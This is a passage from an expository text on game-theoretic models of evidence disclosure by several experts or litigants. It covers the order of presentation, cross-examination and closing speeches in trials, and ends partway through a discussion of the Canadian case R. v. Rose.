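The debaters in the last section could prove only points in their own favour, and the listener had time for only two. Hu and Sobel (2019), in *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure*, remove both limits. In their model, several experts hold the same facts, and each may reveal as much as he likes. In the simplest version, the facts are arranged in levels, and an expert who reveals one level also reveals everything below it. The receiver acts on the highest level that anyone reveals. She always gains from a higher one, because she can ignore whatever she doesn't need, but each expert may prefer any level.

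Hu and Sobel have in mind advisers such as a doctor who describes possible treatments or a mechanic who suggests repairs. The patient can't choose an operation that nobody has mentioned. The model also fits a decision-maker who is waiting for documents.

### A file in four stages

Suppose a board asks a project manager and a finance director about a project that has gone wrong. Both have the whole file. It starts with a progress report that makes the manager look good. The accounts come next and show an overspend that he would have to answer for. The emails come last and show that the director caused much of the overspend. The board needs the report to understand the accounts, and the accounts to understand the emails.

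| Level | What the board sees | Manager's payoff | Director's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Report | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Report and accounts | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Report, accounts and emails | 2 | 0.5 |

If both hand in their documents at the same time, the only equilibrium is level 3, where the board sees everything. If the board were going to see nothing, the manager would hand in the report. If it were going to see only the report, the director would add the accounts. If it were going to see the report and the accounts, the manager would add the emails.

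When the two report in turn, the outcome depends on who reports last. If the director is last, she will bring the board up to level 2 from any lower level. The manager gets 1 if he leaves her room to do that and 2 if he reveals the whole file, so he reveals it. If the manager is last, he adds the emails if the director has released the accounts, but otherwise stops at the report. The director gets 0.5 if she releases the accounts and 1 if she doesn't, so she withholds them.

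| Procedure | Final level | Manager's payoff | Director's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Manager, then director | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Director, then manager | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Director, manager, director | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

The manager does better by going last and the director by going first, so they would agree on the one order in the table that leaves the board with only the report.

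Giving the director a right of reply restores full disclosure, though she never uses it. The manager knows she would respond to the report by disclosing the accounts, so he reveals everything himself and she has nothing to add. The right leaves her half a point worse off, so she would gladly waive it beforehand, but a board that wants to see the whole file shouldn't let her. Giving the manager another turn after hers would undo the benefit, because he would have the last turn again.

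### Why full disclosure is fragile

As in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, full disclosure is always an equilibrium when two or more experts report at once. The board's case is unusual because it has no other equilibrium. When there are several equilibria and the facts are fully ordered, every expert likes the one with the least disclosure at least as much as any other, because an expert who preferred more disclosure could have revealed more himself.

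Suppose the emails also embarrass the manager, so that his payoff at level 3 is 0.5 instead of 2. There are now equilibria at levels 2 and 3, and both officials prefer level 2. They can still end up at level 3 if each hands in the emails because the other is doing so. But this would be strange, because the manager does at least as well by handing in only the report, whatever the director does, and better if she holds the emails back. The director does at least as well by stopping at the accounts.

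In game theory, one strategy *weakly dominates* another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Hu and Sobel delete all weakly dominated strategies, then repeat the process with those left until none is dominated. They prove that if the facts are fully ordered and no expert is indifferent between two levels, only one outcome survives, which is the experts' favourite equilibrium. In the changed example, the board sees the accounts but never the emails.

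In their slides for an earlier version, *Sequential versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (2018), Hu and Sobel raise the same doubt about other models with fully revealing equilibria, including cheap talk. They argue that such equilibria go against the senders' interests and conclude that a receiver can't rely on simultaneous disclosure.

Repeated deletion requires difficult reasoning, as Hu and Sobel acknowledge. An expert may have to work out what another expert has ruled out, and what that rules out in turn. But the objection has little force in the changed example, because each official can reject handing in the emails without knowing anything about the other's payoffs.

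Full disclosure still happens if, at every lower level, some expert wants to reveal more, even if not everything. In the original example, both officials prefer the report alone to the whole file, but the board gets the whole file because at each stage one of them wants to take the next step. If instead each expert has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it, the receiver learns only as much as the expert with the highest favourite wants to reveal, and she could have learned that by consulting him alone.

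### What the receiver needs to do as well in sequence

Hu and Sobel show that when the facts are fully ordered and there is no indifference, no sequential procedure reveals more than the outcome that survives when the experts report simultaneously. They also show that the receiver can always design a sequence that reveals as much. To do so, she may need to choose the order, return to an expert she has already heard, and commit to stopping.

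Choosing the order was enough for the board, but in Hu and Sobel's five-level example the receiver needs all three powers. She learns nothing new at level 1 and everything at level 5. From best to worst, the first expert ranks the levels 2, 4, 1, 5, 3, and the second ranks them 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. Both rank full disclosure next to last, but it is again the only equilibrium if they report simultaneously.

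| What the receiver can do | Highest level she can secure |
|---|---|
| Choose the order | 2 |
| Choose the order and return to an expert | 2 |
| Choose the order and commit to stopping | 4 |
| All three | 5 |

To reach level 5, the receiver asks the first expert, then the second, and promises to stop there if the second has brought her to level 3 or higher. Otherwise she will go back to the first. Suppose the first expert opens with level 1 or 2. If the second adds too little to end the process, the first will settle on level 2 on his next turn. The second prefers level 3 to level 2, so he reveals enough to reach level 3 and the receiver stops. Level 3 is the worst result for the first expert. If he had opened with level 4, the second would have gone on to level 5. The first expert can bring about only level 3 or level 5, so he prefers level 5, where everything is revealed.

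The promise to stop matters because the receiver will want to break it. At level 3, she could return to the first expert, who would go on to level 4, the level the second expert likes least. A second expert who expected this would never reveal level 3, so the first could safely reveal almost nothing in his opening. If the receiver can make the promise believable, she never has to keep it, because the first expert's opening already leads to full disclosure.

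Li and Norman found that when the order of turns is fixed in advance, an early turn is usually redundant if the speaker has a later one. In the five-level example, returning to the first expert helps only because what the second expert reveals determines whether the first speaks again.

The general method starts from what the receiver could learn by asking only one expert. In the example, the first expert would reveal level 2. From there, the second would go on to 3 if he had the last word, then the first would go from 3 to 4, and the second from 4 to 5. The receiver consults the experts in reverse order and stops as soon as someone has revealed at least as much as those still waiting would have produced. Each expert therefore decides what to reveal knowing what will happen if he reveals less.

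A receiver who designs her own sequence can't be made worse off by having another expert available, because she doesn't have to consult him. An added expert could do harm in Li and Norman's model, where he had to speak at a particular point in the order.

Designing the sequence takes detailed knowledge of what each expert wants. Simultaneous reporting uses the same rule whoever the experts are, which Hu and Sobel consider an advantage. Consulting experts in sequence has an advantage if each consultation is expensive, since the first expert may reveal everything that the whole sequence would. Hu and Sobel suggest that this may be why patients see doctors one at a time, although journal editors usually send a paper to several reviewers at once.

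### More than one kind of fact

The equivalence can fail when the facts don't form a single order. Suppose two department heads know the same two facts, one embarrassing to the first head and the other to the second. Each head would prefer that neither fact comes out, then that only his rival's does, then that both do, and last that only his own does. Hu and Sobel give these outcomes payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

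Neither head would reveal his own embarrassing fact, because withholding it is at least as good whatever the other does. But a head who expects his rival to expose him will expose the rival too, and get 0 instead of −1. If they report at the same time and each expects the other to expose him, the receiver learns both facts. Deleting dominated strategies leaves both this outcome and the one in which both heads stay silent.

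If the two heads speak in turn, the first can stay silent and let the second see it. The second then has no reason to expose him, so the receiver learns nothing. Simultaneous reporting can therefore reveal more than any sequence, but only if the heads distrust each other.

Sequential reporting can instead reveal more when an expert is indifferent. In another of Hu and Sobel's examples, the second expert doesn't care whether the receiver gets the last piece of information. He reveals it in one equilibrium of the sequential game, but full disclosure never survives when the two experts report at once. A receiver would be unwise to count on this, since the second expert has no reason to prefer revealing the information.

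### Claims that stand unless somebody disproves them

In Hu and Sobel's model, experts can show everything they know. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study informed speakers who address a decision-maker in turn and can prove only some of their claims. They find that surprisingly little proof is enough if the speakers want opposite things. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, describes the rule behind this result as one where the decision-maker believes any claim unless another speaker refutes it.

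Suppose a court must set the damages for a flood. The claimant and the defendant both know that the right sum is $40,000, but neither can prove it. The claimant names a figure, and the court accepts it unless the defendant proves it wrong, in which case the court accepts the defendant's figure. If the claimant says $40,000, the defendant can't disprove it, because it is true. If the claimant says $60,000, the defendant produces an invoice that disproves it and names $40,000 or less, so the claimant gains nothing by exaggerating.

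The defendant needs only enough evidence to rule out any figure that is too high, because the claimant has no wish to name one that is too low. The court only has to know that the parties' interests conflict and to ignore objections that come without proof. By contrast, the minister in Krishna and Morgan's model had to know each official's exact bias to tell which objections were self-serving.

Two turns are enough if the claimant knows the truth and reasons well. If he names $60,000 by mistake, the defendant can disprove it and name $20,000, and the court will accept a figure that is just as wrong. The claimant would then need a reply to disprove the lower figure. In this procedure, a reply mainly protects against errors, since the threat of refutation already deters lies.

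Mathis points out that the rule relies on competition between senders whose interests conflict, so it can't work with only one sender. It can also fail with two if they share an interest in silence. When the director speaks before the manager, for example, each could show that the file contains more than the report, but both prefer not to. In an earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, Lipman and Seppi (1992) mention lobbying, political debates and trials as possible applications. In lobbying especially, it may be hard to tell whether the parties are really opposed.

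### When evidence is costly to show or to hide

Showing evidence often costs money. A company facing a lawsuit has to pay lawyers to sort and redact its documents, and disclosing them may give away trade secrets. Hiding evidence can cost money too. In January 2015, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims about deaths and injuries over eleven years.

In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study how such costs change what senders disclose. Each sender may or may not have his own piece of evidence, as the two sides in a trial often do, so the senders don't share the same facts. A sender who has evidence can show it or pretend to have none. The pieces of evidence are independent given the state. A sender who wants the receiver's belief to be high shows his evidence if it is favourable enough, and the least favourable evidence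 he would show is his *disclosure threshold*.

Suppose a lone sender's payoff is the probability the receiver finally assigns to the state he favours, minus 0.1 if he discloses his evidence. If he stays silent, she will assign that state a probability of 0.4. His threshold is evidence that would bring her to 0.5, because disclosing it gives him 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, the same as silence.

Suppose a second sender will speak after him, and that the second message works like a test that is right 80 per cent of the time in either state. After silence from the first sender, a favourable result raises the receiver's belief from 0.4 to about 0.73, and an unfavourable one lowers it to about 0.14. The first sender has seen his own evidence, so he thinks the two results are equally likely. He therefore expects her belief to average about 0.435, which makes silence worth more to him than disclosure. His threshold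 rises, and he discloses less than he would alone.

The receiver expects her belief to average 0.4 after the second message. The first sender expects it to move towards 0.5 because he thinks 0.5 is nearer the truth. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that this holds generally when there are two possible states, a result they call "information validates the prior". If two people start from different beliefs, each expects new information to bring the other's belief closer to their own on average, and more informative evidence to bring it closer still.

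If hiding evidence carries a penalty of 0.1 and showing it carries none, the effect reverses. A lone sender is now indifferent between showing and hiding evidence that would bring the receiver to 0.4 when silence would leave her at 0.5. He expects the same test to pull her belief after silence down to about 0.46. Subtracting the penalty leaves him a payoff of about 0.36 from silence, so he discloses more than he would alone. Kartik and colleagues show that in both cases the effect on the first sender grows as the second becomes more likely to have evidence. The direction doesn't depend on whether the second sender is an ally or an opponent.

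A penalty for concealment therefore makes a second speaker useful in two ways, because he adds evidence of his own and makes the first speaker more forthcoming. When disclosure is costly, he still adds evidence but makes the first speaker less forthcoming. Kartik and colleagues construct examples with simultaneous reports in which adding a second speaker leaves the decision-maker worse off, even when the two speakers are opponents. They think this qualifies the case for adversarial procedures, because disclosure is expensive in litigation.

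If messages don't directly affect the senders' payoffs, each sender discloses exactly what he would disclose alone, whether or not the second has heard the first. Each piece of evidence multiplies the receiver's odds by a fixed factor, so whatever the odds were before, it is worth showing if its factor is higher than the one silence would bring. The senders therefore disclose the same evidence whether they speak in turn or at once.

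Costs break this link because the same evidence moves some beliefs much further than others. Suppose the second speaker has a document that would double the odds if he showed it, while his silence would multiply them by 0.8. If the first speaker has left the receiver's belief at 0.5, showing the document instead of staying silent raises her final belief by 0.22, which is worth a cost of 0.1. If the first speaker has left her belief at 0.95, showing it raises her final belief by less than 0.04, so the second speaker stays silent. When the two report at once, the second speaker has to decide without knowing which case he is in.

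Speaking in turn thus lets the second sender spend money only when the matter still looks open. But the first sender adjusts to what he expects the second to do, and if disclosure is costly, he holds back more as the second becomes more informative. Kartik and colleagues find that either procedure may be better for the receiver. Their only firm ranking for the sequential game is that, when concealment is costly, she always does better with both senders than with the first alone.

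## Which side presents its evidence first at trial

In common-law trials, the prosecution or plaintiff calls its witnesses before the defence calls any. Lawyers usually justify this order by the presumption of innocence, since nobody should have to answer an accusation before hearing it. Some also think it helps the accused. Williams wrote in 1963 that the best reason for the English order was that defence counsel can see the prosecution's case before deciding whether to put the client in the witness box. Damaska argued in 1973 that a prosecutor may gain something from making the first impression, but that a defendant would lose far more by having to argue before knowing how the prosecution's case would develop.

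In *The First and Last Word in Debates*, D'Agostino and Seidmann (2020) examine this argument with a model of verifiable disclosure. The argument holds up fairly well when both sides can call the same witnesses, but it can fail when they can't.

### A trial as a game

D'Agostino and Seidmann describe a trial as a series of phases. Both sides make opening statements, then the prosecution calls its witnesses and the defence cross-examines them. The defence may then ask the judge to acquit at once because the prosecution hasn't met its burden of proof. If the judge refuses, the defence calls its own witnesses and the prosecution cross-examines them. In unusual circumstances, the prosecution may call further witnesses to rebut surprise testimony. Both sides then make closing statements, and the judge or jury gives a verdict.

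The model keeps the two rounds of witnesses, the burden of proof and the verdict. One side calls its witnesses first, the other follows, and the judge then acquits or convicts. The judge wants to avoid mistakes, while each side cares only about winning. A *witness* is any testimony, document or object that truthfully rules out at least one possible state. The judge doesn't know which witnesses a side could have called but didn't.

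The model represents the burden of proof by requiring the side that goes first to call at least one witness. The side that goes second may call its own witnesses, recall the first side's, or call none. A defendant who went first would therefore bear the burden.

There are often several equilibria, so a side's preferred order could depend on which one the parties play. D'Agostino and Seidmann therefore say that a side prefers an order only if it likes every outcome that order can produce at least as much as every outcome the other can produce, and strictly prefers at least one outcome to one of the other's. The side makes this comparison before it knows the facts or its witnesses. If both orders can produce the same two outcomes, neither side prefers either order. Because the test is so strict, it is easier to prove that a side can't prefer to go first, but that result doesn't mean that going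 first never helps.

### When both sides have the same witnesses

Discovery rules, which make the parties disclose evidence to each other before trial, bring many civil cases close to this situation. D'Agostino and Seidmann prove that neither side can then prefer to present first, and that either may prefer to present second. The side that goes second can call any witness the first side could have called. For any equilibrium in which a side goes first and wins certain cases, there is another in which it goes second and wins at least those cases.

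Their main example can be told as a burglary case. A neighbour and a shopkeeper each know something about the defendant's movements, and a camera may have recorded the break-in. Suppose the judge convicts only if she is at least 90 per cent sure the defendant is guilty, and that 100 defendants divide as follows.

| Defendants | Number | Witnesses available to both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 60 | Neighbour, shopkeeper, recording |
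| Innocent | 4 | Neighbour |
| Innocent | 17 | Neighbour, shopkeeper |
| Innocent | 19 | Shopkeeper |

Whichever side goes first, there is an equilibrium in which the judge convicts only the 60 guilty defendants. If the defence goes first, there is also an equilibrium in which she convicts four innocent defendants as well. In this second equilibrium, guilty defendants call only the neighbour, and innocent defendants call everyone they can. Four of the innocent defendants have no witness but the neighbour, so the judge can't tell them from the guilty. She convicts when she hears only from the neighbour, because 60 of these 64 defendants are guilty. A guilty defendant could also call the shopkeeper to pass for one of the 17, but the prosecution would then show the recording. This threat deters him, so the prosecution wins without showing it.

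This can't happen if the prosecution leads. Suppose the prosecution called only the neighbour against guilty defendants and still won. The judge would have to convict even when the defendant called the shopkeeper in reply, because otherwise every guilty defendant would do so. The prosecution could then win in the same way against the 17 innocent defendants who have both witnesses. With those 17 included, the judge would be less than 90 per cent sure and would acquit. So the prosecution has to show the recording whenever it has one, and the judge makes no mistakes.

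In this example, both sides prefer to follow, and the judge prefers the prosecution to lead, as it does in practice. In a mirror-image example, the defence holds the unused proof, and the judge has a reason to want the defence to lead. D’Agostino and Seidmann show that, with shared witnesses, the judge can prefer one order over the other only if both sides prefer to follow.

The wrongful convictions depend on the prosecution withholding a recording that it could show without effort or expense. If it showed the recording against every guilty defendant, the judge would realise that a defendant against whom it produced only the neighbour was innocent. Some theorists rule out such equilibria by assuming that people tell the whole truth unless they gain by doing otherwise. D'Agostino and Seidmann reject that assumption for trials, but a prosecutor with a recording of the crime seems quite likely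 to play it.

Extra rounds would not protect the four. If the sides took turns until one of them passed, a prosecution that went first could hold the recording back and still show it later, so the wrongful convictions would be possible in either order. The main result also requires that each side can call as many witnesses as it likes. If each could call only one, both might prefer to go first even with shared witnesses.

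### When the sides have different witnesses

Damaska's argument seems strongest when the defendant doesn't know what evidence the prosecution has. D'Agostino and Seidmann give an example in which such a defendant should still want to present his evidence first.

A defendant is guilty only if he had both a motive and an opportunity. One witness can prove motive and another can prove opportunity. An innocent defendant had only one of the two, and both sides have the witness who proves that one. A guilty defendant has both witnesses, but the prosecution has only one, and he doesn't know which. Suppose the judge again has to be 90 per cent sure, and that the cases divide as in this table, which also gives the verdict under each order.

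| Defendants | Number | Prosecution leads | Defence leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, motive only | 48 | Acquit | Acquit |
| Innocent, opportunity only | 2 | Convict | Acquit |
| Guilty, prosecution can prove motive | 30 | Acquit | Acquit |
| Guilty, prosecution can prove opportunity | 20 | Convict | Convict |

If the prosecution goes first, it calls its only witness. Of the 78 defendants for whom the witness proves motive, 30 are guilty, so the judge acquits. Of the 22 for whom the witness proves opportunity, 20 are guilty, or about 91 per cent, so she convicts. The two innocent defendants in this group can't win acquittal by replying, because a guilty defendant could give the same reply.

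If the defence leads, a guilty defendant has to guess which witness the prosecution has. He calls the motive witness, since the prosecution has the same witness in 30 cases out of 50 and then can't prove opportunity. In the other 20, the prosecution proves opportunity and wins. Because guilty defendants never open with the opportunity witness, the judge can safely acquit the two innocent defendants who do.

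Each side prefers to present first. The prosecution wins 22 convictions when it goes first and 20 when the defence does, so defendants win two more acquittals by going first. The judge also prefers the defence to go first, because the two extra convictions under the usual order, with the prosecution first, are both mistakes.

A guilty defendant who follows and hears the opportunity witness has nothing useful to say, so he may as well stay silent. His silence doesn't help him, and it hurts innocent defendants who can't be told apart from him. A defendant who didn't yet know which case he would be in would promise to reply differently if he turned out to be guilty, but once guilty he would have no reason to keep that promise. D'Agostino and Seidmann show that a binding promise by the follower would produce the same verdicts as letting the defence lead. Leading works as a commitment because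 the guilty defendant has to choose his witness before he can adapt to the prosecution's.

Only the two innocent defendants gain by presenting first, so the preference for that order belongs to someone who doesn't yet know the facts, such as a person writing the rules.

Going first can also help a side prove that it has a particular witness. Suppose that if the defendant is guilty, both sides can call the same clerk. If he is innocent, he can still call the clerk, but the prosecution has only a witness who clears him. The prosecution can therefore prove guilt by calling the clerk first. If the defendant calls the clerk first, the prosecution can only recall the clerk, which doesn't prove guilt because it could do the same if the defendant were innocent. When the defendant is innocent, the prosecution gains nothing by calling the witness who clears him, because the judge will acquit anyway.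 But if the prosecution stays silent, the judge can't tell innocent cases from guilty ones and may acquit in both. The prosecution would do better if it could commit to revealing evidence of innocence.

The burden of proof is another reason for the prosecution to lead. In another example, the defendant has the same witness whether guilty or innocent, while the prosecution has a different witness in each case. If the defendant leads, the prosecution may stay silent in both cases, and the judge may wrongly acquit. If the prosecution leads, it has to call someone, and its choice lets the judge tell the cases apart. Discovery can leave the judge worse off by making the sides share their witnesses, because the prosecution could then open with the defendant's witness in both cases and the judge could no longer tell them apart.

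D'Agostino and Seidmann constructed these examples to show what is possible, and they mention others in which the same three considerations favour following. In some examples, a party that could make a binding promise would also do better by following than by leading.

They think Damaska's argument combines two advantages of following: a defendant can tailor his case to what the prosecution has presented, and he can respond to witnesses he didn't expect. The results for shared witnesses support the first, but the motive example shows that a defendant who faces such surprises may still do better to lead. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2017) mention a similar concern about grand juries in *The First and Last Word in Debates*, a version of the paper from three years earlier. The police officer who shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, testified early, and a commentator named Cassell said this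 put the officer at a disadvantage by tying him to statements that jurors might later find inconsistent.

### Who should choose the order

Judges have some freedom to change the order. According to the practice text *Proof*, New York trial courts have inherent authority to vary the sequence of a trial. The legal scholar Emily Spottswood would go further and have a neutral person arrange both sides' witnesses to reduce the influence of first impressions.

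D'Agostino and Seidmann also examine what happens if the defendant chooses the order after seeing which witnesses are available. They say a defendant in an Italian criminal trial may ask to do this. With shared witnesses, he is never better off with this choice than if he always presents second, and he may be worse off. The judge is never better off giving him the choice than using either fixed order.

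Choosing the order can hurt the defendant because the judge may treat his choice as evidence. In the burglary case, she might expect all defendants to lead and convict any who asked to follow, since no witness there can rule out guilt. The four innocent defendants with only the neighbour would then have to lead, and she could convict them as before. Every outcome that is possible under either fixed order remains possible when the defendant can choose.

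The 2020 paper also stated that a defendant could never prefer always presenting first over being able to choose the order. The version published in a journal in 2022, *The Order of Presentation in Trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2021), reaches the opposite conclusion. It gives a counterexample in which either fixed order always produces the right verdict. When defendants can choose, some innocent ones present first, so the judge becomes more suspicious of those who present second, and she convicts an innocent defendant among them.

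### Questioning the other side

D'Agostino and Seidmann assume that questioning brings out everything a witness knows, so cross-examination has no separate role in their model. Cross-examination does have a separate role in Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (*Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*, 2026).

In the numerical example, a plaintiff and a defendant each spend effort looking for evidence. There is always one item, which points the right way 70 per cent of the time. Half the time there is also a second item, which is conclusive. The court doesn't know how many items exist, and the plaintiff bears the burden of proof. If the plaintiff finds a favourable first item and an unfavourable second one, he shows only the first. The defendant can answer with the second if he has found it.

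If he hasn't found it, a speech in reply would give the court no new information, but his lawyer's questions to the plaintiff can reveal signs of whether the plaintiff is hiding something. Cross-examination in this model tests whether the plaintiff withheld evidence. It provides no direct evidence of the disputed fact, and an honest plaintiff sometimes fails the test.

The defendant's lawyer picks questions that make the plaintiff fail as often as possible, while keeping failure just damaging enough that the plaintiff loses the case. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example designs his investigation the same way, and neither helps the decision-maker. About half the plaintiffs who face these questions fail, and about half of those who fail deserved to win. For a given amount of investigation, the court makes as many errors with cross-examination as without it, but more of them go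 against the plaintiff.

Both sides also investigate less. The plaintiff is less likely to win with whatever he finds, and the defendant can rely on questions instead of evidence. The court's decisions therefore get worse overall.

Courts can limit the damage by allowing *redirect examination*, in which the plaintiff's lawyer asks further questions after cross-examination. The lawyer can then separate answers that strongly suggest concealment from those that only look bad. The cross-examiner expects this and asks only questions whose effect redirect would not undo, so in equilibrium the plaintiff's lawyer has nothing to add.

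| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Concealing plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

With a different set of possible questions, the court decides correctly 71.7 per cent of the time with cross-examination alone and 76.0 per cent with both cross-examination and redirect, so allowing no questioning would be best. Redirect helps the court learn more from the evidence the plaintiff finds, but he still looks for less evidence than he would if nobody could question him. Fluet and Lanzi find the same pattern when the defendant's lawyer refuses on principle to question a plaintiff who he knows has hidden nothing.

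Cross-examination followed by redirect gives the court the same information it would get from a neutral examiner who could ask the same questions. Fluet and Lanzi mention a dispute in the United States over cross-examination in campus hearings on sexual assault. Under one proposal, the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask only those most likely to clarify the case.

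## The last word and the right of reply in court

After the last witness has testified, the lawyers tell the judge or jury what they think the evidence proves. These closing speeches add no evidence, so their order would make no difference to a listener who had already drawn every correct conclusion from the testimony. Real jurors need help drawing those conclusions, so the order can matter, and lawyers have argued about who should speak last since at least the nineteenth century.

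| Criminal court | Order of closing speeches |
|---|---|
| United States, federal | Prosecution, defence, prosecution |
| Massachusetts | Defence, prosecution |
| England and Wales | Prosecution, defence |
| Canada, if the defence calls no witnesses | Prosecution, defence |
| Canada, if the defence calls witnesses | Defence, prosecution |
| Germany | Prosecution, defence, any reply by the prosecution, then the accused in person |

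The prosecution bears the burden of proof in all these courts, and people use that fact to defend opposite rules. Some think the prosecution should speak last because it has the harder task, while others think the defence should, because nobody should have to answer an accusation before hearing all of it.

### Two speeches for the prosecution

American federal courts have followed Rule 29.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure since December 1975. The committee notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* (2015) give two reasons for it. The drafters wanted the same practice in every federal court, and they thought a defendant should know what the prosecution has actually argued before deciding whether and how to reply.

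The second reason explains why the defence speaks after the prosecution, but not why the prosecution then speaks again. Lawyers usually justify the rebuttal by the burden of proof. The government has to convince every juror beyond reasonable doubt, while the defence needs only to raise a doubt, so the government should have a chance to answer the doubts raised. But the rebuttal is also an argument for conviction, and the defendant has to finish speaking before hearing it, so the committee's reason, if it is a good one, counts against allowing the rebuttal.

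At least ten states use the federal order, according to the Boston Bar Association. It adds that this may differ little from having the defence go first, since the prosecution has the last word in both. The association says defence lawyers who want the last word treat a trial as a safeguard against government overreach when it should be a search for the truth. That is a fair complaint about favouring the defence for its own sake, but it isn't evidence that the truth comes out more often when the prosecution speaks last.

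The federal order protects the defendant only if the prosecution's first speech has some content. When Congress reviewed the rule, the House Judiciary Committee said that a prosecutor who gives up the first argument also gives up the rebuttal. In *United States v. Smith*, a methamphetamine case, a trial judge in North Carolina nevertheless let the government skip its first argument and still answer the defence. Judge Wilkinson (2020), writing for the federal appeals court, held that this was an error because it made it harder for the defendant to rebut the government.

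Florida lets a prosecutor who makes no first argument still make a rebuttal, which the federal court forbade. Under *Rule 3.381. Final Arguments*, in the version dated January 2026, the prosecutor loses that rebuttal if the defendant makes no closing argument. A defence lawyer facing a silent prosecutor can therefore speak without knowing what the prosecutor will say, or stay silent so that neither side gives a closing speech. Silence might suit a defendant whose case is already clear from the evidence, but it's a poor choice if the case needs explaining.

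### The defence last in England

England once had a rule much like Canada's, under which the prosecution spoke last if the defendant called witnesses other than himself. The Attorney General and the Solicitor General, the government's senior lawyers, could claim the last speech in any case they prosecuted in person, even if the defence called no witnesses.

Parliament ended both practices with the *Criminal Procedure (Right Of Reply) Act 1964*. The prosecution's "right of reply" now comes after the defence evidence and before the defence's closing speech, so the prosecutor can reply to the defence's witnesses but not to its final argument.

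*The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020* allowed the prosecutor to make a closing speech if the defendant had a lawyer, if the defendant had called another witness to the facts, or if the court gave permission. Defendants who represented themselves and called no such witness might therefore face no closing speech from the prosecution. Mosby (2025), in *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2025*, reports that a new consolidated set of rules would replace these on 6 October 2025. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* then changed only one rule in the part on Crown Court trials, the rule on what happens after a conviction. The 1964 Act is still in force, so the defence still speaks last.

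The English order, in which the defence speaks last, follows from the idea that the accused should hear the whole accusation first. But if defence counsel misstates the evidence in that speech, the prosecutor, who has to prove the case, has no automatic right to correct the mistake. The problem is limited because the court may let a party make further representations until the jury retires, and an English judge sums up the evidence for the jury after both speeches. American federal judges may also comment on the evidence, but they seldom do, so correcting such mistakes depends more on the prosecutor's rebuttal.

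### The accused's own last word in Germany

Under section 258 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure, the prosecutor speaks first and the defence second. The prosecutor may then reply, but the accused always has the last word. Even if a lawyer has already spoken for the defence, the court must ask the accused personally whether he has anything to add.

If German judges hear more evidence after the accused has spoken, they must offer him the last word again. If they forget, an appeal court will set the judgment aside unless it can rule out that the omission affected the result. The reason usually given is the constitutional right to a hearing. The verdict will fall on the accused and not on his lawyer, so he should have the chance to address the judges himself before they decide.

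The accused could use his last word to make factual claims that nobody can test unless the court reopens the evidence. The judges may take what he says into account, whether it helps or hurts him. But they must also establish the facts, so they may have to reopen the evidence if his claim matters. The prosecutor can then question him or call a witness, and the closing speeches begin again. The accused still speaks last, but he gains little by holding back a new claim until then.

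### *R. v. Rose*

In Canada, under section 651 of the Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), the accused may address the jury last if no one, including the accused, testifies for the defence. Otherwise the prosecution may speak last. If several people are tried together and any of them testifies or calls a witness, all of them must speak before the prosecution.

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld this rule by five votes to four in *R. v. Rose (J.)* (1998). Jeffrey Rose was accused of strangling his mother. He admitted hitting her shortly before her death, but said he had gone out, come home to find she had killed herself with a coaxial cable, panicked, and disposed of her body. She had a history of severe mental illness and suicide attempts. Pathologists for both sides agreed that the physical evidence fitted suicide and homicide equally well.

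The last defence witness was one of these pathologists, Frederick Jaffe. Under cross-examination, he said that this kind of strangulation would have turned her face blue until somebody removed the cable, and that a reasonably skilled observer would notice. Rose had already testified, and nobody had asked him about the colour of her face. Rose's lawyer didn't question Jaffe further about it.

Before the closing speeches, Rose's lawyer asked to speak last, or at least to reply to the Crown. The judge refused, so the lawyer spoke first and didn't mention the blue face. The Crown then raised it twice, arguing that Rose hadn't mentioned a blue face, so there probably wasn't one, and his account of finding her was false. The defence could have answered in one sentence that nobody had asked him about it, but it had no turn left to speak. The judge also declined to review Jaffe's evidence for the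 jury, which convicted Rose of second-degree murder.

#### The majority

Rose relied on the right to make *full answer and defence*, which the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects. The Supreme Court of Canada's (1998) summary of the main opinion, by Justices Cory, Iacobucci and Bastarache, divides this right into two parts. The narrower part is that the accused must know the whole case against him before he presents his own evidence, and the broader part is that he must be able to defend himself against everything the state does to convict him. The justices held that defending oneself doesn't always mean answering what has already been said.

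The majority reasoned that the accused knows what he has to answer by the time of the closing speeches. The Crown has set out its theory in an opening statement and shown through its questions how it reads the evidence. It can't refer to evidence the defence hasn't seen, and the law limits what it may say in closing. Rose's lawyer heard the cross-examination of Jaffe and should have realised why the Crown cared about the blue face. He could have asked Jaffe to clarify, asked to recall Rose, or dealt with the point in his speech. The majority saw leaving it out as a tactical choice.

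They also denied that speaking last is a fundamental advantage, citing three psychological studies from the 1960s, a 1978 book on psychology in court, and the observations of experienced appeal judges. They said many defence lawyers prefer to speak first, while the evidence is fresh in the jury's mind. If the two positions are equally good, the accused loses nothing by being assigned one of them, and he doesn't have to choose between calling witnesses and defending himself fully. Justice L'Heureux-Dubé, who wrote separately, agreed that Rose hadn't shown any inherent advantage for the Crown.

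They also did not think that speaking first undermined the presumption of innocence, because the judge must tell the jury that the Crown has to prove guilt.

#### The dissent

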